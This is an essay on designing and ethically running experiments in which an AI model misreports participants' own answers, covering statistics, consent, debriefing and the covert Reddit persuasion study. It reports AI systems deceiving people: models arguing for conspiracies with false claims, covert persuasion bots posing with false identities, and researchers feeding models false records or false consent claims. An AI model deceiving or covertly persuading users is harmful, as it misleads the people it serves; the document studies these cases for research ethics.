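One possible cause is familiarity. People look longer at the face or answer they are given, and people often like things more the more they see them. To test this, Johansson and colleagues had another 20 people look for ten seconds at some of the faces they had rejected, without pretending that they had chosen them. These participants repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% among people who had been misled. Familiarity may have contributed, but believing that they had chosen the face also made a difference.

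The first of the three main explanations comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who proposed in the 1960s that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, as they would work out someone else's. A person who sees a 75 for tradition under their own name can reasonably conclude that tradition matters to them. Strandberg and colleagues favour this explanation and see nothing irrational in the inference, since a person's past answer is normally good evidence of their views.

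The second explanation is self-persuasion. When Ben looks for reasons to value tradition, he may find some that convince him, and they would still convince him if he learned that the 75 was a mistake. Long before research on choice blindness, experimenters had people argue for positions they knew were not their own, and this also shifted their attitudes. Self-persuasion therefore doesn't require a false belief about an earlier answer.

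The third explanation is that people misremember: when asked again, they try to repeat their earlier answer but recall the altered one, or a blend of the two. Strandberg and colleagues note that people who accepted an alteration moved, on average, about half the distance from their original answer to the altered one, as they would if they gave equal weight to both. The average would be the same if half of them moved the whole distance and the rest didn't move, so researchers should check the distribution of individual shifts.

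The three explanations make different predictions for the tradition rating:

| Explanation | If the person only confirms the altered answer | On new statements about tradition | After learning their real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an attitude from the apparent answer | Shifts | Shifts | Mostly returns to the original view |
| Persuading oneself by arguing | Shifts little or not at all | Shifts, especially where the arguments apply | Keeps much of the shift |
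| Misremembering the answer | Shifts | Shifts little or not at all | Returns to the original view |

Self-persuasion alone cannot explain the Lund results, because people who only confirmed an altered answer, without being asked for reasons, also shifted, by nearly 20 mm if they accepted it. They may still have thought of reasons silently. Complete overwriting of memory is also unlikely, because Sagana and colleagues found that people could often still recall their original ratings. The main cause is more likely self-inference or a partial blend of the original and altered answers in memory, and arguing for the altered answer may add to the shift.

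The Lund experiments can't separate those two because they repeated the same statements in every session. Using new statements in a later session would separate them. If someone who accepted a 75 for "Tradition matters to me" also gives a higher rating to "I like to keep up my family's customs", they are not just repeating a number they half remember. The researcher would need to check in the pilot that answers to the two statements normally correlate.

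The last column of the table requires more care. At the end of the study, the researcher could show participants their real first answers and ask for one more rating. Many people would move towards an answer they had just seen, whatever the reason for their earlier shift. Participants who received a faithful summary should therefore also see their first answers and rate again. If the altered group still valued tradition more after that, the arguments they had made would be a plausible cause.

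A fourth account, cognitive dissonance, holds that people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it. Its predictions are often almost the same as self-inference's. Johansson and colleagues preferred self-inference mainly because the pupils of people who missed a swap had shown no sign of tension. That argument weakened when the Lund researchers later reported that pupils also widened somewhat on accepted swaps.

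### Timing the follow-ups

Answering the first follow-up can affect answers to the second. Everyone in the Lund experiments marked a new answer within minutes, so a week later they may have remembered that answer as their own and repeated it to be consistent. If so, the immediate questionnaire helped preserve the change it was meant to measure. A researcher can check this by having a random half of the participants skip the statements about tradition in the immediate questionnaire. If that half's tradition ratings have shifted less after a week, answering the early questions partly caused the change to persist.

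At each session, after people give their new ratings, the researcher can also ask them what they first answered. This distinguishes people who know their view has changed, such as someone who now rates tradition at 45 and remembers answering 20, from those who believe they have always held their current view.

Reporting persistence as a percentage of the first day's shift can mislead when that shift is uncertain. If the first day's shift is 3 mm but could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 6 mm, a shift of 2 mm a week later could be a third of the original, all of it or more. The researcher should report both shifts in millimetres, each with its margin of error, and calculate a percentage only if the first is clearly above zero.

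Follow-ups are conventionally held after a week because participants will usually come back after that long. The Lund results don't show whether the remaining 5 to 7 mm would last for a month. Calling everyone back several times would let them practice the same answers, so it would be better to randomly assign each person to a single follow-up after one week, one month or three months. Each group needs its own control participants, who receive faithful summaries, because people's views of tradition will ordinarily change more over three months than over one week.

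## Setting the sample size and analysing the results

The number of people a study needs depends on what the researcher will compare. The study below compares people who receive an altered summary with people who receive a faithful one. The study and all its results are invented.

Participants rate how much ten values matter to them, from 0 to 100. An answer of 30 or less, or 70 or more, counts as strong. People with no strong answers leave the study before software randomly assigns the rest to two equal groups. For each remaining participant, the software also picks one strong answer at random, called the target answer. An assistant summarises all ten answers in a chat. In one group, the summary puts the target answer on the other side of the scale, so a 20 for tradition becomes "Tradition matters a good deal to you". The other group gets a faithful summary. Everyone rates the ten values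 again later that day and a week later, without seeing the summary.

### Counting everyone

The main estimate is how much further the target answers have moved after a week in the altered group than in the faithful group:

effect = average shift in the altered group − average shift in the faithful group

In symbols:

D = mean_altered[s(Y₁ − Y₀)] − mean_faithful[s(Y₁ − Y₀)]

Y₀ is the first rating of the target answer and Y₁ is the rating a week later. The sign s is +1 for low answers, which an alteration would raise, and −1 for high answers, which it would lower. Someone who moves from 20 to 27 has a shift, s(Y₁ − Y₀), of 7, and someone who moves from 85 to 80 has a shift of 5. Regression to the mean would produce shifts like these in both groups, so target answers must also be chosen for people who get faithful summaries.

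Each average includes everyone in the group who gave a new rating, even those who spotted the alteration and corrected it. Leaving them out would make the groups less comparable, because the faithful group also contains people who would have spotted an alteration, and researchers can't identify those people to leave them out too.

Removing people who spotted the alteration from only one group can create a false effect. Suppose the alteration has no influence, and in each group half of the participants have firm views that don't move and half have loose views that drift by 4 points in a week. Both groups then shift by an average of 2 points. People with firm views are better at spotting the alteration. If dropping everyone who spotted it leaves four people with loose views for every one with firm views, the altered group's average shift rises to 3.2 points, and the researcher would report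 an effect of 1.2 points that doesn't exist.

This mistake is common. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals. In 35, the researchers selected participants or adjusted the results using something the treatment could have affected. The bias this causes can go in either direction and be of any size. Adjusting for something measured before assignment, such as the first rating, is safe and can make the estimate more precise.

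*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, uses the term "treatment policy" strategy for the approach that counts everyone. The effect on only the people who would miss the alteration is a "principal stratum" effect. It is also of interest, but estimating it requires extra assumptions, so it should be a secondary result.

### How many people to recruit

In the first Lund experiment, altered answers had shifted 4.6 points further than unaltered ones after a week. The replication found a larger difference, so 4.6 is a fairly cautious target. The sample size also depends on the standard deviation of the change, which measures how much people's shifts vary. We assume it is 20 points, though a pilot would give a better figure.

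n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

n = 2 × 7.84 × 20² / 4.6² = 296.4

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, which allows for a shift in either direction. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is 4.6 points. The researcher therefore needs about 300 people per group.

The required sample size is sensitive to the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 25, each group would need 464 people. Halving the difference to 2.3 points instead would quadruple the original sample to nearly 1,200 per group. Lakens points out in *Sample Size Justification* that the customary 80% power has no solid justification. Raising it to 90% would take about 400 people per group.

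Lakens also recommends planning for the possibility that there is no effect. The study needs 324 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 4.6-point difference if the true difference is zero. This is slightly more than it needs to detect a difference of that size.

Each group needs 324 people still taking part after a week. In the replication by Strandberg and colleagues, 32 of 264 people (12%) failed to return or had equipment trouble. Dividing 324 by 0.88 gives 368, so the researcher recruits 370 per group. An online study may lose more people than one on a university campus, but even if a fifth drop out, 296 per group will remain.

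Another 200 people, 100 per group, answer questions about errors on the first day and then leave the study, so that the questions can't influence anyone's later ratings. The group size depends on the precision the researcher wants. A yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so measuring a share to within 10 points takes (1.96 × 50 / 10)², or about 96 people. The researcher recruits 940 people in total.

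### Why four alterations are not four people

Altering several answers per person produces more data without more participants, but those answers carry less information than the same number from different people. Some people are more alert than others, and anyone who has caught one alteration may look for the next.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people each faced four swapped AI responses and reported 18 of the 200 swaps. If each swap had independently had a 9% chance of being reported, about 34 people would have reported none, but 39 did, which suggests that reports clustered within people.

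The number of reports per person would then also have had a variance of 4 × 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.328. The real variance depends on how the 18 reports were divided among the other 11 people. The most even division is seven people with two reports and four with one. The most uneven is two people with four reports, one with two and eight with one. Squaring the counts and adding them up gives 32 in the first case and 44 in the second:

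most even: (32 − 18²/50) / 49 = 0.521, which is 1.6 times 0.328

most uneven: (44 − 18²/50) / 49 = 0.766, which is 2.3 times 0.328

Dividing 200 by the unrounded ratios shows that the swaps carry the information of only about 86 to 126 independent ones. The confidence interval widens accordingly:

| How the reports were divided | Equivalent independent swaps | Reporting rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
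| As if all swaps were independent | 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| As evenly as possible | 126 | 9% | 5.1% to 15.3% |
| As unevenly as possible | 86 | 9% | 4.6% to 16.9% |

The first row matches the interval published in *Aligning to Illusions*, which is 86.2% to 94.2% for unreported swaps. The correction leaves the 9% unchanged but widens the interval by up to 50%.

The Lund experiments show a similar pattern. In the first, 45 of the 140 participants corrected neither alteration and 39 corrected both. If corrections were independent, those numbers would have been about 37 and 33. The variance in the number of corrections per person was about 1.2 times what independence predicts, both in this experiment and in the replication. The increase is smaller than in the swapped texts partly because each person saw only two alterations.

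The intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike one person's responses are, is useful for planning the sample size. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* calculates it by subtracting 1 from the variance ratio and dividing the result by one less than the number of observations per cluster. This gives about 0.2 for both Lund experiments and 0.2 to 0.45 for the swapped texts. At 0.2, altering ten answers per person would provide only about as much information as 3.6 independent alterations, while giving participants many more chances to discover the trick.

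AI researchers face the same problem when they test a model with several questions about each passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on one such test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that even the usual correction for grouping gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. It recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. Because 50 people is a small sample, the widths in the last two rows of the table are best read as rough minimums.

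The invented study avoids the problem by altering only one answer per person. A researcher who alters more than one should use a model that allows for differences between people and, as Strandberg and colleagues did in their replication, between statements.

### Reading the results

| Measure (invented results) | Altered summary | Faithful summary | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing: doubted the target answer during the chat | 163 of 370 (44%) | 26 of 370 (7%, false alarms) | 37 points (31 to 43) |
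| Noticing: said afterwards that the target answer was wrong | 58 of 100 (58%) | 9 of 100 (9%, false alarms) | 49 points (37 to 59) |
| Acceptance: let the target answer stand | 233 of 370 (63%) | 355 of 370 (96%) | −33 points (−38 to −28) |
| Adoption: average shift the same day | 12.4 | 1.3 | 11.1 (8.2 to 14.0) |
| Persistence: average shift after a week (main outcome) | 6.8 (322 people) | 1.9 (328 people) | 4.9 (1.8 to 8.0) |

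During the chat, 44% of the altered group expressed some doubt about the target answer, compared with 7% of people whose summary was correct, so the alteration accounts for about 37 of the 44 percentage points.

Asking people afterwards identified more who had noticed the alteration, but also produced slightly more false alarms. If people who missed the alteration call the target answer wrong as often as people with faithful summaries do, the share who noticed is (58 − 9) / (100 − 9), or about 54%. The true share may be lower if some people spotted the error only when asked.

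Of the 163 people who expressed doubt, 137 corrected the answer and 26 let it stand. Another 207 accepted it without comment, so 63% accepted it in total. Only about 46% seem to have missed the alteration, so many people must have noticed it and accepted the answer anyway.

On the same day, target answers had moved 11.1 points further in the altered group. After a week the difference was 4.9 points, or 44% of the same-day difference. The interval runs from about 2 to 8 points, so some of the adoption persisted, but how much is uncertain. The two groups lost similar numbers of people (48 and 42), so there is little sign that the alteration made people drop out.

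The 63% in this table is the acceptance rate, which includes people who noticed the substitution and said nothing. It therefore doesn't measure how many people adopted the assistant's description without noticing. The average shifts don't measure this either, because many small shifts and a few large ones can produce the same average.

A better way to answer the question is to count people who had moved to the other side of the scale after a week and never reported a problem with the target answer, either in the chat or in questions at the end of the last session. Suppose that, among those who returned, this was true of 55 of 322 people (17%) in the altered group and 33 of 328 (10%) in the faithful group. The alteration would then have increased this outcome by about 7 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 12. This comparison still includes everyone who returned, because noticing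 is part of the outcome rather than a reason to exclude people. It misses people who moved only part of the way, and it can't identify those who noticed but never said so.

### What to fix in advance

Several of these figures would look different under another reasonable rule. If only outright corrections counted as noticing, for example, the 44% would fall to 37%. The researcher should therefore preregister the study, which means depositing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan for this study would settle the following:

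- The main outcome is the rating of the target statement after a week, in its original wording. All other results are secondary.
- A remark counts as noticing if it says that the target answer is wrong, unfamiliar or too strong. Complaints about the assistant's style do not count.
- Reasons for exclusion must come from before assignment, such as a duplicate entry or the lack of a strong answer. People whose chat failed stay in the main analysis.
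- The researcher reports how many people each group lost, and repeats the analysis under different assumptions about how the missing people would have answered.
- Recruitment stops at 940 people, whatever the early results look like. *Sample size justification* asks for an honest account of why the sample is its size, and a limited budget is an acceptable reason.
- The smallest effect that matters is 4.6 points in either direction.

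The last item is the hardest to justify. The argument here is that a smaller shift would mean an assistant's summary has less influence than altered answers on a researcher's tablet had in Lund. Someone responsible for an assistant with millions of users might reasonably care about a shift of 2 points, and would need a much larger study to detect it. Still, when Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, gave 57 memory researchers materials to help them set such a threshold, most managed it.

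Plans sometimes have to change, for example because the software breaks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers report changes to a trial's objectives and the reasons for them. They should report changes to the rest of the plan in the same way.

### When the difference is close to zero

Suppose instead that the difference after a week had been 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.6. The result would not be significant, but it would be wrong to report that the alteration had no effect, because a difference of 5 points would also fit the data.

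A researcher can use an equivalence test to support the claim that an effect is too small to matter. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the data rule out an effect of −4.6 or lower and the other for whether they rule out an effect of 4.6 or higher. Both must be significant at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −4.6 and 4.6.

| Difference after a week | 95% interval | 90% interval | What to report |
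|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2.3 to 3.9 | −1.8 to 3.4 | Any effect is smaller than 4.6 points |
| 2.5 | −0.6 to 5.6 | −0.1 to 5.1 | Inconclusive |
| 4.9 | 1.8 to 8.0 | 2.3 to 7.5 | There is an effect, but it may or may not reach 4.6 points |

Sample size can determine which of these conclusions a researcher reaches. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which carrying heavy boxes lowers people's mood by 0.32 points, and the smallest change that matters is 0.5 points. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group, the same 0.32-point drop is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than 0.5, so the researcher can conclude that carrying the boxes affects mood, but too little to matter.

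How to interpret a null result for adoption also depends on how many people noticed the alteration and how many accepted the altered answer. If 90% of people corrected it, their later ratings probably stayed the same because they caught the error. If 90% let it stand and their ratings still didn't change, approving the answer had little effect on how they saw themselves, and an assistant that stored it would keep a record that its users had approved but didn't believe.

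## Consent, deception and debriefing

If a researcher tells participants that an assistant will misreport one of their answers, they will look for the error, and the study will measure how well they search. Without that warning, participants can't decide whether they object to being deceived. Most deception experiments deal with this by explaining everything at the end. That is harder here because some participants may see themselves differently by then, and a more effective alteration leaves the researcher with more to correct. In the Lund experiments, people's opinions still leaned towards the altered answers a week later.

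### What the rules allow

Many psychologists work under the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) (research standards reprinted in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*). Standard 8.07 allows them to deceive participants only if the study promises significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants as early as they can, "preferably at the conclusion of their participation" (same wording in Radford University's *Deception in Research*, 2024), and no later than the end of data collection. Participants may then withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 also requires researchers to correct any misconceptions they know about, and to limit the risk of harm if there is good reason to delay the explanation.

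These standards clearly allow a one-week delay. But if a study recruits for six months, they also allow a delay in which the first participant could wait that long for an explanation. It is also unclear what counts as a misconception. Ben wrongly believes that he rated tradition high, and a researcher can correct that. But if he has also come to value tradition more because he thought about his family's rituals, he isn't mistaken about any fact.

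Universities often add conditions on the use of deception. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) limits deception to studies with minimal risk and rules out deceiving people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. A researcher can't ask participants what would affect their willingness without revealing the deception, but can describe the whole study to similar people and ask whether they would have joined. If a fifth say no, the study fails that condition for a fifth of its likely participants.

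US federal rules offer two routes, the easier of which exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults from most of the usual requirements. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires such an intervention to be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing, and the study must meet privacy conditions. A study that deceives people about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they agree in advance to being unaware or misled.

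In guidance published by HHS (2017), an advisory committee interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, although researchers may collect data for longer. An altered summary on Monday and a questionnaire the following Monday could therefore qualify. But the exemption excludes significant adverse lasting effects, and a persistence study is designed to detect lasting effects, so someone has to judge whether a shift of five points out of 100 on tradition is significant or adverse.

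The other route is for an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, to waive or alter the normal consent process. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets five conditions:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researcher could not practicably carry it out otherwise.
- If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do without it.
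- The change does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

A review board that alters consent may let the researcher leave out the purpose and procedures, but it may not drop the requirement to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. A board can drop that requirement if it waives consent altogether. In a study that swaps people's self-descriptions, the board would have to decide whether a reasonable person would want to know that an assistant will misquote them. Many probably would, so there is good reason to tell them at least that some information may be wrong.

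"Minimal risk" is also hard to apply. It means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine tests. Assistants already misdescribe their users, so a wrong summary by itself may seem ordinary, but people aren't usually asked to defend one. Using daily life as the standard also means that researchers could do more to people simply because commercial assistants had become less reliable.

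The federal rules cover only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a company that pays for its own test on its users may fall outside them.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative or deceptive AI techniques since February 2025. The ban applies when a technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An altered tradition rating that the researcher soon corrects would probably not meet that test, but an altered answer about whether someone wants to leave their job might.

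The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A chatbot built for one study therefore seems to be exempt, while the Act seems to cover swapping people's self-descriptions inside a commercial assistant. It is less clear whether the Act covers a study chatbot that runs on a commercial model, and a researcher in Europe should take legal advice before using one.

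### How earlier studies told people

Strandberg and colleagues described the general purpose and outline of their study beforehand without mentioning that the tablet would move some answers. Participants could leave at any time and have their data erased. After the second follow-up, the researchers explained the alterations before asking people to sign a form releasing their anonymised data. In the first experiment, they telephoned the four people who had missed the last session. In the earlier Lund studies of moral and political opinions, researchers explained the trick soon afterwards and showed people their original answers. This left less time for a false belief to have consequences, but it also prevented researchers from measuring persistence.

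Researchers have less contact with participants in online studies. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu obtained consent through the recruitment platform's standard procedure and explained the swaps in writing after the task. No participant asked to withdraw their data. Wu collected no personally identifying information, which protects privacy but makes it harder to reach participants who leave early.

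A written explanation is easy to provide, but people who approve a wrong summary without reading it may also skim the correction. The researcher should end with a question, such as "Which of your answers did we change?", and show the explanation again to anyone who gets it wrong.

Asking for data consent after the explanation gives people a real choice because they know what they are agreeing to. It can also bias the results, since if people who feel foolish withdraw more often, the remaining participants will seem more alert than the full sample was. The researcher should report how many withdrew from each group. Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* states that, under the APA code, researchers whose design involves deception may wait until debriefing to ask for permission to use recorded conversations.

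### The cost of waiting a week

For a week, a participant may act on an answer they never gave. Someone who believes they rated tradition at 75 might agree to host a family celebration, or tell a partner that they want a religious wedding. Their memory of the original answer also fades, so when the researcher shows them that answer, they are less able to check that it is theirs.

Participants who drop out are the hardest to help, and the researcher knows the least about their reactions. In the invented study of 940 people, 48 of the 370 who received an altered summary and had a second session didn't come back. A 1982 APA principle, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, gives researchers who delay an explanation a "special responsibility" to monitor the research and prevent damage to participants. This is hard to do without a way to reach people, so researchers should agree on a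 contact method with every participant at the start.

The delay may also be unnecessary. A researcher can first run a smaller study in which everyone answers the fresh questionnaire and receives the explanation on the same day. If that study rules out any shift large enough to matter, the researcher has little reason to make hundreds of people wait a week.

### Whether an explanation undoes the change

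People can keep a belief about themselves after learning that its basis was false. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some participants that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Then they explained that the feedback had been fixed in advance. Participants told they had done well still rated their performance and ability higher than those told they had done badly.

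A likely reason is that people had found explanations for their supposed success or failure, and those explanations still seemed true. Someone might have decided they were good at the task because they read a lot of novels, and they still read a lot of novels after the debriefing. Ben is in much the same position with his family rituals. In a second experiment, some participants also heard how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This fuller debriefing generally removed their false impressions of themselves.

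In a newer test with AI, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and some then talked with a model that argued for it, often with false claims. Afterwards the researchers told them about the deception and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims.

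| | Rise in belief after the misleading chat | Fall after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 13.6 points | 19.2 points | 5.8 points lower |
| Second experiment | 11.9 points | 15.4 points | 3.2 points lower |

One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the misleading chat and ended at 10%.

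This is encouraging, but an explanation that moves people past their starting point does not restore their original view. That hardly matters for conspiracy theories, because nearly all of the theories were false, but with tradition there is no correct answer. If someone began at 20, rose to 35 and fell to 10 after the debriefing, the study would have pushed them away from their own opinion twice.

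The second conversation could also use evidence about the world. An assistant can show that condensation trails are made of ice, but the only evidence it can show Ben that he doesn't care about tradition is his earlier answer. Costello and colleagues also measured belief straight after the correction, when participants could easily see which answer the researchers thought was right. A later measurement would show whether the correction lasted.

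The misleading conversations had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. After the debriefing, a researcher who alters the tradition rating should therefore check both the altered opinion and related ones, such as how much family customs matter.

The Lund experiments don't show whether returning the original answers undoes the change, because participants gave their last ratings before the debriefing. A researcher could test this by returning everyone's answers, giving a random half the fuller explanation that Ross and colleagues used, and asking for new ratings a week later. The group with faithful summaries would again serve as the comparison.

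### Learning something unwelcome

Debriefing can upset people. Researchers call it inflicted insight when a study shows participants a flaw in themselves that they hadn't asked to learn about. The standard example is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which people learned that they would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks if an experimenter told them to. Many were anxious afterwards, though 84% of former participants later told Milgram they were glad or very glad to have taken part.

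Missing a changed answer is much milder, but it may still hurt people who pride themselves on knowing their own minds. Most people who missed every swap in the first faces experiment had expected to notice one. Under the federal advisory guidance, this kind of reaction counts as a harm. One example in the guidance is a study with a simulated dating app on which every student is eventually rejected. That study does not qualify for the exemption, even though the students agree to some deception, partly because the debriefing may leave them ashamed.

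Participants can often work out whether they missed the change once they see their original answers, even if the researcher doesn't tell them. The researcher should instead explain that about half of the altered political opinions in the Lund study also went uncorrected, and that trusting a record of one's own answer is usually sensible. This explanation should come before participants see what they wrote in defence of the altered answer, and they should be able to choose whether to see it.

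### Risks that come with an assistant

People tell assistants things they would not write in a questionnaire. About half of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues analysed had psychological content, and a swap based on such material could involve a divorce or an illness. A study that uses its own chatbot can also collect this kind of material. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked participants who already used AI to bring a handoff document from their usual model, so that the new platform could follow their preferences. That made the study more realistic, but a researcher who only needs to alter one rating does not need so much personal information.

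Users of a live product have usually agreed to its terms of service, but that is very different from agreeing to take part in research in which an assistant may misquote them. They may also be using the assistant to make a decision that day.

If the assistant stores memories, the participant could also keep seeing the altered description after the researcher has corrected it. For example, an assistant that saves "tradition matters a good deal to the user" may use the sentence months later when suggesting holidays or drafting a speech. A study should use a separate account with memory turned off, and someone should check before the debriefing ends that the altered text is gone.

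Deceiving participants could raise or lower their trust in AI. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, one group used an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income when the conversation allowed it. Their trust in the platform did not detectably differ from that of people using the ordinary version, but they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who had just talked with the misleading model trusted AI more than before, by half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants may therefore leave a swap experiment with too much trust if nobody explains the deception, or with too little if the explanation makes them doubt accurate summaries as well.

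AI developers have their own rules against deception. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, basically never to lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included a default rule against misleading users, which explicit instructions from a developer or user could override. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, so researchers should check the current wording.

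These rules do little to stop a researcher from deceiving people. The researcher can have software insert the altered summary, so the model doesn't write it. A model given only the altered record can repeat the false answer without lying, because nothing in its input shows that the answer is false. A researcher can also lie to the model directly, as a team from the University of Zurich did.

### The Reddit experiment

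From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team posted AI-written comments, without users' knowledge, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the comments came from dozens of accounts and that researchers read them before posting. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than a thousand comments.

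Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that some accounts in the Reddit experiment posed as people with a particular personal history, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent". A draft of the findings reported that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed.

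The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told the forum in April 2025 and complained to the university. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers replied that they understood why the lack of consent made some users uncomfortable, and that their work could help protect online communities from malicious uses of AI. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

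The researchers said that a university ethics committee had approved the work. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the committee had reviewed a project of four studies, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers did not follow the advice. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that they later decided not to publish, that the study's leader received a formal warning, and that the university promised stricter reviews.

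The experiment went well beyond the deception in a typical choice blindness study. Nobody had agreed to take part in research, and the false identities involved experiences that some readers had probably had themselves. Researchers could not debrief people who read the comments without replying, because they had no way to identify them. A careful review could have found all of these problems in advance, but the committee had only an advisory role and could not stop the study.

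### Whether covert studies are ever justified

The best argument for covert research is that people may behave differently if they know they are being studied. Companies and propagandists don't ask for consent, so tests on forewarned volunteers could underestimate what these groups can do. The Zurich team argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent was low risk, and said the forum's reaction showed that the study had caused harm.

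Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call that experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they defend open experiments that serve the public. Velez and colleagues show that a realistic study can at least tell people they are taking part. Their 3,160 participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive information, but not which assistant they had. The review boards at Yale and Columbia both judged the study exempt, although it lasted eight weeks, far longer than the single day in the advisory guidance. The boards may have relied on a different exemption or read the rule more loosely.

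Velez and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may have weakened the effect of the assistant's quiet arguments, which moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. But general awareness doesn't always protect people. Warnings about biased autocomplete did not reduce its influence, and *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants knew that the AI was trying to persuade them.

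Keeping the whole study secret from participants would add risk for little gain in a test of altered self-descriptions. Concealing the particular alteration is easier to defend, because researchers can't test whether people notice a false record on their own once they have pointed it out. Even so, researchers should conceal the alteration only to answer that question, and only when a study without deception has failed to answer it.

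### Workable limits

1. Try an honest design first. Tell people that one sentence in their summary may be wrong and ask them to find it. If many fail even while searching, the researcher already knows that such errors are hard to catch. Profiles with foils can show whether people recognise a wrong description of themselves. Neither design shows how often people notice an error they aren't looking for, so a swap may still be necessary.

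2. Leave out symptoms, trauma, sexuality and any decision the person is about to make, including a vote. Before random assignment, let participants mark subjects they don't want to discuss. Tradition is a harmless topic for many people, but perhaps not for someone who has just left a strict religious family. Exclude children, people in a mental health crisis and people who depend on the assistant for emotional support.

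3. Get agreement in advance. Brown University asks researchers to tell people that they won't explain some parts of the study until it has ended. For a swap, the form should go a little further:

> An assistant will talk with you about your values. Some of what you read may be inaccurate, and we can't explain the full purpose until the end. We will explain everything within eight days, and you can then decide whether we may keep your answers.

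The second sentence resembles the warnings users already see under many chat windows, so it may not make them much more suspicious. A pilot with two versions of the form could test this.

4. Alter one answer, once, in an account made for the study. Give participants a way to stop and get the explanation immediately, and have someone ready to respond if they become distressed. The review board should see a timetable for the debriefing, which BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* also asks for.

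5. Return the original answers beside the altered one, and explain that the researcher chose the alteration for reasons unconnected with the participant. Explain too that reasons people gave for the altered answer may go on feeling convincing. Ben can keep his family rituals, but he should know that they had nothing to do with his first rating. Contact everyone who missed the last session the next day, by the method they agreed to.

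6. Ask everyone for another rating a week after the debriefing, along with a question about whether the study still bothers them. A small remaining difference could go undetected. If the altered group has not returned to the level of the faithful group, the researcher should contact its members again, and should not run the same alteration on anyone else until a better debriefing has worked.

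## Comparing experiments with ordinary use of assistants

In the invented study of 940 people, the altered summary raised by about 7 percentage points the share who crossed to the other side of the scale without ever reporting a problem. This is not an estimate of how many users assistants affect this way, because the researcher gave everyone in the altered group a wrong description. In ordinary use, the description may be right, the user may never read it, or it may not affect anything. A swap experiment measures the effects of an error, so researchers need other evidence of how often errors occur.

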